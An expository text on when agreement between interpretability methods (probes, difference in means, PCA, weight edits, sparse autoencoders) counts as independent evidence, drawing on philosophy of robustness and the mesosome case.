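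Schupbach (2015), in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, favours an account in which diverse evidence works by eliminating rival explanations. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, part of the motivation is that results are hardly ever independent given that a hypothesis is false, because it can be false in many ways. Suppose someone sees grains of one type of pollen jittering in water and then sees the same with other types. This rules out the shape of the first type of pollen as the cause, but not a vital force in all pollen or an effect of the water. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that the results only need to be independent with respect to plausible rival causes. That standard is reasonable for practical work, but a cause that nobody has thought of still contributes to a.

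Using methods with different mechanisms is the obvious way to avoid shared artifacts. Stegenga and Menon use the term "ontic independence" for methods that depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, and they argue that many philosophers have wrongly treated it as sufficient. Their counterexample is a murder case in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while among the others both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

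The hair test and the blood test both work properly and share no important assumptions, but the traits they measure are correlated differently in the two groups. Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived, and they don't suggest that such cases are common. Using methods with different mechanisms is still useful because it makes shared errors less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the likelihood ratios multiply.

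### The mesosome and other false agreements

In the 1950s and 1960s, microbiologists believed they had discovered a bag of membrane inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. The evidence looked varied. Philip Fitz-James, who named the mesosome in 1960, had preserved bacteria with several fixation techniques, observed the structure with electron and light microscopes, and reported seeing it in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species and tested them to try to learn their function. According to Hudson's *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003), microbiologists had retracted the discovery by the early 1980s. Most had concluded that mesosomes were artifacts of how they prepared specimens for the microscope.

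Stegenga and Menon think this was a case of "pseudorobustness", in which seemingly diverse evidence passes through the same bottleneck. If preparing a specimen creates the structure, detecting it with several microscopes does not show that living bacteria contain it. This explanation fits the preserved bacteria well but fits Fitz-James's observations of living bacteria less well, and Stegenga and Menon do not explain what went wrong in those observations.

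The historian Nicolas Rasmussen drew a more radical conclusion in 1993. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) reports his argument that mesosomes were a test case for robustness and that robustness failed, because for 15 years microscopists had treated images of specimens prepared in various ways as support for something that did not exist. Rasmussen also denied that they had used robustness to decide between conflicting observations. He thought the episode resembled what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, in which scientists judge whether an experiment worked by whether it gave the right result, even though the right result is in dispute. Stegenga and Menon mention a pattern in Rasmussen's account that fits this description, in which microscopists cited agreement as evidence for mesosomes but explained disagreement away as a difference in experimental setup.

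Culp replied that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. *Defending Robustness* argues that the more robust body of data was ultimately evidence against mesosomes, and that microscopists were justified in using robustness to conclude that mesosomes were artifacts. On this view, using robustness corrected the error, although it took a long time.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected Culp's reading as well. Hudson argued that microbiologists believed results from experimental processes they had judged reliable, rather than counting how many methods agreed. Hudson calls this "reliable process reasoning". This account fits the fact that new ways of fixing bacteria helped to change their minds. If a technique damages cells less, one good image from it can outweigh many older images.

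Culp and Hudson disagree less than it may seem about what counts as good evidence. Microbiologists had reason to trust a new fixation technique if it avoided the damage that older techniques might have caused, and an advocate of robustness would also want a technique with different errors. Under the probability model, too, a single result from a method without a shared artifact can be much stronger evidence than fifteen years of agreement between methods that have it. Rasmussen's criticism remains strong against anyone who merely counts methods, and it is also a warning that a whole field can take many years to notice an error its methods share.

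Theoretical models can share errors too. Wimsatt's example is the debate over group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals. In 1978 Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection. Almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter, yet Wade's experiments on flour beetles showed that it could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Every model made at least three of the same five false assumptions, each unfavourable to group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they reproduce. The models had looked independent because most of their assumptions differed.

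Some of the people who built these models were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice against it is not a good explanation. Wimsatt blames a habit, shared by supporters and sceptics, of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals. Interpretability researchers may have similar habits, such as looking only for linear directions.

Methods that all depend on one shared step can still agree on a true conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another is DNA, including chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes and the absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics objected that all six used the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5% protein that the chemical tests would miss. Stegenga and Menon agree that the argument was pseudorobust, though biologists now accept its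 conclusion. Finding a possible shared artifact reduces the support that agreement gives to a claim, but is not evidence that the claim is false.

### One good method or several mediocre ones

Hudson's criticism goes beyond mesosomes. In *Seeing Things* (2013), as Kuorikoski and Marchionni summarise it, he argues that if one method is reliable, researchers do not need the others, and if none is reliable, adding more bad methods gains nothing. This would be right if every method were either perfectly reliable or worthless, but most are somewhere in between. A method that detects 95% of real features and reports false hits 5% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19. Three independent methods that each detect 80% of real features and report false hits 30% of the time have about the same combined ratio when all three report a feature. Agreement between several mediocre methods can therefore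 be as strong evidence as a result from one good method, provided that the methods really are independent.

The calculation also supports part of Hudson's view. It is often easier to improve one method than to show that three methods have no errors in common. But researchers may not know which method is reliable. In *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016) defend the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's advice to use several methods at once when it is unclear how reliable any of them is.

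Hudson thinks that in historical cases, including Perrin's, the additional methods served to check a primary method. Kuorikoski and Marchionni allow that agreement can support either the result or the methods, depending on which was more doubtful beforehand. Agreement mainly supports the result when researchers already trust the methods, and the methods when they already trust the result. When both are doubtful, perhaps for similar reasons, agreement supports neither. Counting the same agreement twice is also a mistake, as when researchers cite a match between an SAE feature and a probe as proof that the SAE works, and then cite the SAE's reliability as further evidence for the feature.

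In *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, Staley (2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. A second test can make that claim more secure by supporting an assumption behind the first test, or by providing backup evidence if the assumption is false. Someone who has steered a model with a direction might value a probe's agreement for this reason, even if it adds little to the probability that the feature is real.

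More varied evidence does not always give stronger support, even when other things are equal. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier studied formal versions of the claim that it does and found that they fail in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested. They conclude that the claim is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

Stegenga and Menon have a further reservation, which applies even when methods are fully independent. Independence guarantees that agreement makes a hypothesis more probable, but that is far from enough to justify believing that the thing exists. Three independent hits in the example above still left a 17% chance that there was no feature. Some philosophers would withhold belief however high the probability. Larraín (2024) describes Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which allows people to stay agnostic about anything they can't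 observe without instruments.

Stegenga and Menon also doubt that experimenters can usually know whether their methods meet the condition for multiplying the likelihood ratios. Kuorikoski and Marchionni are more optimistic because they think scientists can investigate shared errors case by case and gradually become more confident. For instance, neuroscientists long doubted functional MRI because they did not fully understand the physics behind its signal. They came to trust it after researchers electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and found a reliable connection between the stimulation and the resulting images.

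## When methods are independent and when they are not

Interpretability researchers are better placed than neuroscientists to find shared errors. Most of their methods are short formulas applied to activations, so they can often work out on paper how closely two methods must agree. Agreement can have at least four causes besides the claimed feature. Two methods may compute nearly the same quantity, or two interventions may be the same operation written in two ways. Researchers may use the same examples or the same judge for every method. Some property of the model that has little to do with the concept may dominate the measurements. Any of these can act as a shared artifact, which limits how strong the evidence from agreement can be, however many methods agree.

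### Shared mathematics

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, put several popular ways of finding a steering vector side by side. All of them start from the same contrast set of N pairs, with activations h⁺ᵢ for the positive examples and h⁻ᵢ for the negative ones. Difference in means returns Δμ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the gap between the two averages. A logistic probe looks like a different kind of method, because it learns a weight vector w by trial and error. It minimises

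L(w) = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log σ(w·h⁺ᵢ) + log σ(−w·h⁻ᵢ)]

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [σ(−w·h⁺ᵢ) h⁺ᵢ − σ(w·h⁻ᵢ) h⁻ᵢ]

Each σ factor is the probability that the probe currently gives to the wrong label. If training starts from w = 0, all these factors are ½ and every example counts equally, so the gradient is −Δμ/4. A first step of size η against the gradient gives

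w = (η/4) Δμ

After one step, the probe is the difference in means if the data are balanced or the researcher first subtracted the overall mean from the activations. Otherwise, with twice as many positive examples as negative ones, the first step would point along 2μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Later steps give more weight to examples that the probe gets wrong, and w turns away from Δμ. Where it ends up depends on how the activations scatter. If each group has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance Σ, the log odds that an activation is positive are linear in h, with weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. Given enough data and training, the probe approaches that direction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the classical classifier from the first section, reaches it by another route. It chooses the w that maximises

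(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

which is the squared gap between the groups divided by the scatter within them. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, and so w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In the earlier example, with a mean difference of (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 9, LDA returned (1, 1/9). The cosine between the two directions is

(1 + 1/9) / (√2 × √(1 + 1/81)) ≈ 0.78

For Gaussian groups, classifying by projection onto (1, 1) would be right 62% of the time, and onto (1, 1/9) 70% of the time. This noticeable difference on the same data doesn't show that the methods are fairly independent, because their directions could not have differed much more. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ stretches Δμ by different positive amounts along the axes of the scatter, so the cosine between the two directions is always positive. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the Kantorovich inequality implies that the cosine is at least 2√κ/(1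 + κ). For κ = 9 this is 0.6, in any number of dimensions and for any labels, including meaningless ones. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore not be evidence about the concept, even though it is far above the absolute value of about 0.04 typical of two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Real activations usually have much more unequal variances, which makes the guaranteed minimum far lower.

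How closely two methods agree also depends on the researcher's settings. Ridge regression predicts the labels with a penalty λ on the size of the weights, and it returns a multiple of (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. With λ = 0 this is the LDA direction, and as λ grows it approaches the direction of the difference in means. In the example, λ = 8 is enough to raise the cosine with the difference in means from 0.78 to 0.96.

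*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions found by a logistic probe and by the difference in means in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more and the probe's direction had to differ more from the difference in means to separate them. The nearly identical directions that Tigges and colleagues got from the same two methods are therefore unsurprising. Their least similar pair, DAS and k-means, is more interesting because DAS chooses its direction by the effect on the model's answers.

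Some methods with different names find the same direction. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of finding concept directions in vision models, and three of them always got matching scores. FastCAV subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the positive ones. When the groups are the same size, the overall average is (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, so FastCAV returns Δμ/2, where Δμ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. PatCAV divides the covariance between activations and labels by the variance of the labels. If a fraction p of the labels are 1 and the rest 0, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δμ and the variance is p(1 − p), so PatCAV returns Δμ. The three methods' vectors had cosines above 0.99 in every experiment, and any difference in direction comes from numerical error. A reader might mistake their matching scores for three independent confirmations.

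The family a method is assigned to is not a reliable guide to its independence either. *Steering Awareness* (2025) sorts methods into mean-based, probe-based and variance-based families, and puts linear discriminant analysis (LDA) in the variance-based family with principal component analysis (PCA). But LDA's formula is much closer to those of the probe-based methods.

PCA looks for the direction in which data vary most, and researchers often apply it to the differences within pairs, dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ. Without centring, the first component is the leading eigenvector of

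(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ = ΔμΔμᵀ + S

where S is the covariance of the differences around their average. If the squared length of Δμ is much larger than any variance in S, the first component points almost along Δμ. Suppose someone pairs the examples from the two-dimensional case at random. The variances of the two groups add up, so S has 2 and 18 on its diagonal. The first component is then about (1, 16), which has a cosine of 0.75 with the difference in means and only 0.17 with the LDA direction. If the mean difference were ten times as large, the first component's cosine with it would exceed 0.99. Carefully matched pairs, such as template sentences that differ in one adjective, have a similar effect because they make S smaller.

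If the software centres the differences first, it removes the term ΔμΔμᵀ, and with it the reason for the two methods to agree. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, centred PCA would have no variance to analyse, even though that vector would be the perfect answer. On real questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative activations differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the one PCA had found. In the vision benchmark, a PCA method applied to randomly paired face photographs detected concepts with an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for difference in means and 0.5 for guessing.

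Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) offer two versions of PCA in their steering software, EasySteer. One, called "Center PCA", subtracts the midpoint of each pair, which leaves half the pair's difference, dᵢ/2, and its negative, −dᵢ/2. These average to zero, so despite its name this version is equivalent to uncentred PCA of the differences. The software also flips the component if the positive examples have a lower average projection than the negative ones. This is sensible because PCA does not determine a sign, but it guarantees that the component never has a negative cosine with the difference in means, which would also be true of a random direction flipped by the same rule.

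PCA and difference in means can disagree substantially, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between a probe and a difference in means. But a researcher who compares only their effects on behaviour might miss the disagreement. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two sentiment vectors for a Llama model with a cosine of −0.54, one from the mean difference and one from PCA of the activations. Their measured effects on behaviour differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Either most of the difference between the vectors has little effect on the model, or the behavioural test was not sensitive enough to detect its effect.

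### One operation in two forms

Directional ablation changes activations and leaves the weights alone, but a researcher can also remove a direction by editing the weights. If both have the same effect, it is tempting to say that evidence from weights confirms evidence from activations. The algebra in Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, shows that the effects have to match. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, z its input, and d a direction of length one. Ablation removes the part of Wz that lies along d:

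Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The right-hand side is the output of an edited matrix, with no ablation. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and Wz = (5, 0), both calculations give (3.2, −2.4). The residual stream is a sum of such outputs, beginning with the token's embedding. If the researcher edits the embedding and every attention and MLP output matrix this way, along with any constant terms those layers add, no component along d enters the stream. The model then computes exactly what it would under ablation at every layer and token.

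When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction throughout Pythia-2.8b, accuracy on film reviews fell to 62%. Editing the weights to remove the same direction would have given 62% again, because the two operations are equivalent, so the second result would have shown only that their code worked. Ablation at a single layer is not equivalent to a weight edit, because later layers can write the direction back. Ordinary steering is not equivalent either. As Glass and colleagues note, it adds a constant that does not depend on the activations, and no change to the weight matrices can reproduce that.

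Training creates a looser connection between weights and activations. If a layer computes y = Wx, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the chain rule gives

∇W = δxᵀ

Every row of this gradient is a multiple of the input x. Over a batch, the gradients for individual tokens add up, so every row is a combination of the activations that entered the layer. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) used this fact. In *AGZO*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the gradients are by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews and projecting each layer's gradient onto the ten leading directions of the layer's input activations. The cosine between the gradient and its projection was typically close to 1. In a similar check on Llama-3-8B, *ZO-Act* (2026) found that the leading activation direction barely moved during three passes through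 the training data and alone captured a clear portion of the gradient.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on film reviews and finds that the weight changes respond to the same few directions that dominate the activations on those reviews. Much of this match comes from the chain rule and would also appear with random labels, although optimisers such as Adam weaken it somewhat because they rescale each entry of the gradient separately. To learn about sentiment, the researcher has to check which of the directions present in the activations the update favours, and whether it favours them less when the labels are scrambled.

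Sometimes the connection extends to the labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) interprets DPO's first gradient step as a noisy attempt to remove a "toxic" subspace from the weights. The paper's editing method estimates the same subspace from differences between activations and removes it directly. Finding the same subspace with both methods would be good evidence for the derivation, but the derivation would also be a reason to expect the match. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) links prompts to both methods by proving that vector and matrix updates can replicate a prompt's effect on a standard transformer.

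In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared small weight updates with small steering adjustments in the type of MLP that most current models use. To a first approximation, changing the MLP's input and changing its weights affect the output through the same two terms. Weight updates add a third term, which steering can supply if it acts on the MLP's output instead. When they trained a weight update and a steering module together, both learned the same subspace early on. Both were minimising the same loss on the same examples, so this agreement does not show that independent methods converged.

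When Adila and colleagues forced weight updates and steering to learn orthogonal subspaces, the combination outperformed either method alone by up to 3.8%, so the subspace both had found was evidently not the only useful one. The methods also differ in what they can change. Updating the MLP's weights doesn't affect the copy of the input that bypasses the MLP, whereas steering after the whole block changes that copy and the MLP's output together.

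### Shared examples and shared judges

Even methods with unrelated formulas can make the same mistake if they learn from the same flawed examples. CelebA, a dataset in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, contains photographs of faces with labels such as "moustache", "smiling" and "male". In the training photographs, 99.96% of the people with moustaches have the label "male", compared with about 39% of everyone else. A contrast set for moustaches is therefore also a contrast set for men, so the difference in means will mix the two.

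Classifiers can partly separate having a moustache from being male, because the examples without moustaches include many men. For one vision model, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each concept's direction with the most similar direction for any other concept. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for difference in means and 0.17 for a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two groups. The disagreement between methods is more useful here than agreement would be, because it suggests that the labels are correlated.

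A second method is unlikely to correct the first one's mistake when two properties almost always go together in the data. Waterbirds is a collection of pictures in which researchers placed birds on new backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 land birds on land and only 184 on water. Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted directions for the background, but when they chose comparison pictures at random, they got directions that followed the bird. They fixed this by comparing land birds on land with land birds on water, and water birds in the same way, which was a more direct remedy than a new method would have been.

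There are even more ways to go wrong with text, because two groups of prompts can differ in topic, style, length, punctuation or final word. Some of Im and Li's prompt pairs were multiple-choice questions that differed only in the letter of the answer. If the desired answer were more often "A", every method's direction for the desired behaviour would partly be a direction for the letter A.

Methods can agree because the same judge scores their results. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate steered answers to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale, using the same instructions for every method. On the test of whether answers showed awareness of being an AI, the vectors from both kinds of PCA and from the classifier all scored 9.00. They also all scored 9.00 when Im and Li subtracted the vectors instead of adding them. Steering therefore had no measurable effect on this test, and the agreement came from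 what the model writes without steering and how GPT-4 rates it.

Researchers often evaluate sparse autoencoders by having one language model describe a feature and another score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the description's wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, for all four scoring methods and both language models studied. For one scoring method on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

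The choices also affected which features looked best. For three of the four scoring methods, the top ten features from one random draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher would not have noticed this from the average scores, which changed little, or from the descriptions, which remained similar. Some of the variation between corpora may be genuine, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But if a researcher uses the same corpus, draw and describing model for every comparison, none of these effects will show up as disagreement. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed, so their figures don't measure the effect of changing it.

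### A few very large activations

Methods that use different formulas, examples and judges still share the model they analyze. Many language models produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These arise in early layers and help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) showed how strongly these values can affect an analysis.

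One study trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models, where between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). For each model, it repeated the training from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. A feature counted as shared if another run contained a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The study also measured each feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when the feature was set to zero.

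In seven of the ten models, important features recurred less often than unimportant ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Suppose, for example, that an activation is (10, 0, 0), with PC1 as the first coordinate. One run might rebuild it from the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another from (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). With coefficients of about 8.3, both reconstructions are perfect, because the parts outside PC1 cancel. But a feature from the first run has a cosine of only 0.36 with a feature from the second, so they don't match. Setting one feature to zero also ruins the cancellation, which makes that feature look very important. In the first run, it leaves about (5, −6.7, 0), with a large error in the second coordinate, where the activation was zero.

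Delisle and Tan used a TopK autoencoder, which limits how many features can be active but not the size of their coefficients. Its training therefore does not favor a single feature along PC1, which would need a coefficient of 10, over a pair whose coefficients add up to almost 17. When they added a small penalty on coefficient size in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with hardly any change in reconstruction error.

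Massive activations also distort the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total error ≈ (1 − w₁) × error outside PC1

with both errors expressed as fractions of variance. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside PC1, where most of the information about the text presumably lies.

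The main remedy was to remove PC1 before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. In the seven affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding features that point partly along PC1 from the ranking worked almost as well. It also improved results on a test in which Delisle and Tan used five of the top features to switch a verb between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, but reached only 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

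The problem does not appear in every model or layer. In two Gemma-2 models, where the first principal component (PC1) was less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without correction. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all features recurred, so it does not make autoencoders stable overall.

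In this study, massive activations mostly hid agreement, but they can also create it. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but if the large first coordinate is a massive activation, removing it leaves two perpendicular vectors. Similarly, five of the ten autoencoder dictionaries contained one or two features that pointed almost exactly along PC1. These features recurred in every run and were the most reproducible in the study, and they represent something real in the model. But labelling one of them after a concept in the text would probably have been wrong, and repeating the training would not have exposed the mistake.

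### What agreement can still rule out

The table lists what common pairs of methods share and which explanations their agreement still counts against. Its entries apply when the model and layer are the same throughout.

| Pair of methods | What they share | What agreement could still rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means and FastCAV or PatCAV, balanced groups | Everything except the code | Programming errors |
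| Difference in means and a probe, same contrast set | Examples, labels and both group averages | A direction that depends strongly on how the classifier weights noisy axes |
| Difference in means and uncentred PCA of paired differences | Pairs, mean shift and often a rule for the sign | A mean shift that is small compared with the variation between pairs |
| Ablation at every layer and the matching edit to all weights | The direction and the whole operation | Programming errors |
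| Fine-tuning updates and leading activation directions, same examples | Inputs, and a link through the chain rule | Very little about the concept, unless the match weakens with scrambled labels |
| Weight updates and steering trained on the same task | Examples and loss | A subspace that only one of the two forms of training can find |
| Two steering vectors with the same judge | The judge, its instructions and usually the prompts | A behavioural effect peculiar to one vector |
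| Two autoencoders with different random starts | Training objective, data and dominant directions | Accidents of the starting point |
| A probe and an autoencoder feature | Dominant directions, and often the examples used to select the feature | A direction that exists only because someone supplied labels |
| A probe and steering along its direction | The direction itself | Information that a classifier can read but that has no effect on the output |
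| Difference in means and DAS, same prompts | Prompts, labels and template | A direction that merely correlates with the concept in the activations |
| Directions from two contrast sets with different topics and templates | The method, and perhaps the person or model that wrote the labels | Cues peculiar to either set |
| A direction from a contrast set and the shift caused by adversarial inputs | Dominant directions and any common wording | A direction that matters only for the original prompts |

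## What counts as finding the same structure

Even fully independent methods support each other only if they found the same structure. Researchers apply at least five standards for deciding this. Two results may share a direction, a subspace, a set of components, a downstream pathway or only an effect on behaviour.

These standards can conflict. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and later layers depend only on the sum of the first two. Adding either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) raises this sum by 1, so a researcher who compares outputs could not tell the two vectors apart. But the vectors are perpendicular, so comparing their directions would suggest that they have nothing in common.

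### Five kinds of sameness

The usual measure for directions is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A vector's sign matters for steering, since adding −v pushes the opposite way from adding v, but not for ablation, which removes the component along v in either direction. Two vectors with a high cosine can also differ considerably. If u and v have length one and a cosine of 0.9, then v is 0.9u plus a perpendicular part of length 0.44, and a model that responds strongly to the perpendicular part may respond quite differently to the two vectors.

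Researchers can use principal angles to compare features that occupy a plane or a larger subspace. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of these angles. Two subspaces of equal dimension coincide when every angle is zero. If one method finds perpendicular axes for praise and disgust, and another finds the same axes rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, every cosine between the two sets is 0.71 in size, but both principal angles are zero. The largest angle matters most, because any two planes in three dimensions share a line and so have a first angle of zero.

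Jaccard overlap is a common measure for comparing sets of components, such as attention heads or the connections between them. It is the number of shared members divided by the number that appear in either set. The six-head and nine-head versions of the sentiment circuit in GPT-2 small overlap by 6/9, or 0.67. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, instead divide by the size of the smaller set, which would give 6/6, or 1. The choice matters more when the sets differ greatly in size. If a circuit of 300 connections shares 270 of them with a circuit of 1,200, the overlap is 0.90 by their formula and 0.22 by Jaccard's.

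Two circuits can contain the same components and still pass on different information. Cheng and colleagues therefore also test whether circuits are interchangeable. They measure how well a circuit C carries the effect of a steering vector by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The metric m scores how strongly the model favours the steered response over the unsteered one. m(M) is the score when the whole model responds to the steering, m(C) is the score when only the connections in the circuit respond and the rest keep their unsteered values, and m(∅) is the score when nothing responds. To test interchange, a researcher finds the circuit for one vector, steers with another, and checks whether faithfulness stays high. A circuit that includes nearly the whole model would stay faithful for any vector, so the test needs a comparison with random circuits at least as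 large.

The last standard is that the vectors from the different methods have similar effects on behaviour. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. But one vector might make a review more positive by strengthening praise and another by suppressing disgust, and a sentiment score would not distinguish them.

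| Kind of sameness | Measure | What follows from an exact match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine similarity | The same pathway and behaviour, if the layer, token positions and strength also match | The label that researchers give it |
| Subspace | Principal angles | The same effect from ablating the whole subspace | The directions within it and their steering effects |
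| Components | Jaccard overlap | The same parts take part | What those parts pass on |
| Downstream pathway | Interchange of circuits | One circuit is enough to carry both effects | The starting directions and the resulting behaviour |
| Behaviour | Matched behavioural effect | The same average score on the chosen test | Everything inside the model |

Only an exact match in direction guarantees much about the other four. A shared pathway does not guarantee similar behaviour, because v and −v may act through the same circuit with opposite results. Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar directions either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, that were nearly perpendicular (the largest cosine was 0.086) but all changed behaviour mainly along one axis, which the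 paper calls agency.

### Why a cosine depends on the coordinates

A cosine requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but training may give no reason to prefer it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of a language model, where the probability of word y after context x is

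P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The vector λ(x) represents the context x, and γ(y) represents the word y. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the dot products and probabilities unchanged.

A model's predictions do not determine the cosines between its words or concepts. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns the second direction into (1, 10) and lowers the cosine to 0.10. Shrinking the original axis tenfold instead gives (1, 0.1) and raises the cosine to 0.995. If the context vectors change to compensate, all three versions make identical predictions. Training depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it cannot favour one version for its accuracy.

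Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed in both ways at once. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. Under some further assumptions, one such product is

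⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. This product does not depend on the coordinates. Replacing γ with Aγ turns the covariance into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel:

(Aγ)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Aγ′) = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

In LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular by this measure, while related concepts, such as pairs of languages, were not. Adding a vector for gender made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the preference between "king" and "King".

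However, the definition does not fully determine the inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues choose the remaining d for convenience and admit they have no principle for choosing them. Their method also applies only to the final layer, whereas most steering and probing uses a model's middle layers.

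A more serious objection is that the perpendicular concepts may be weak evidence about meaning. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that this pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Multiplying by the inverse covariance removes correlations between directions across the vocabulary, which tends to make unrelated directions perpendicular whatever they represent. The related concepts that stayed close together are therefore better evidence for the proposal than the many nearly perpendicular pairs.

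Ordinary cosines may still be informative in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, gradient descent can make independent concepts almost perpendicular by the ordinary dot product. Other solutions would predict equally well, but training tends not to reach them.

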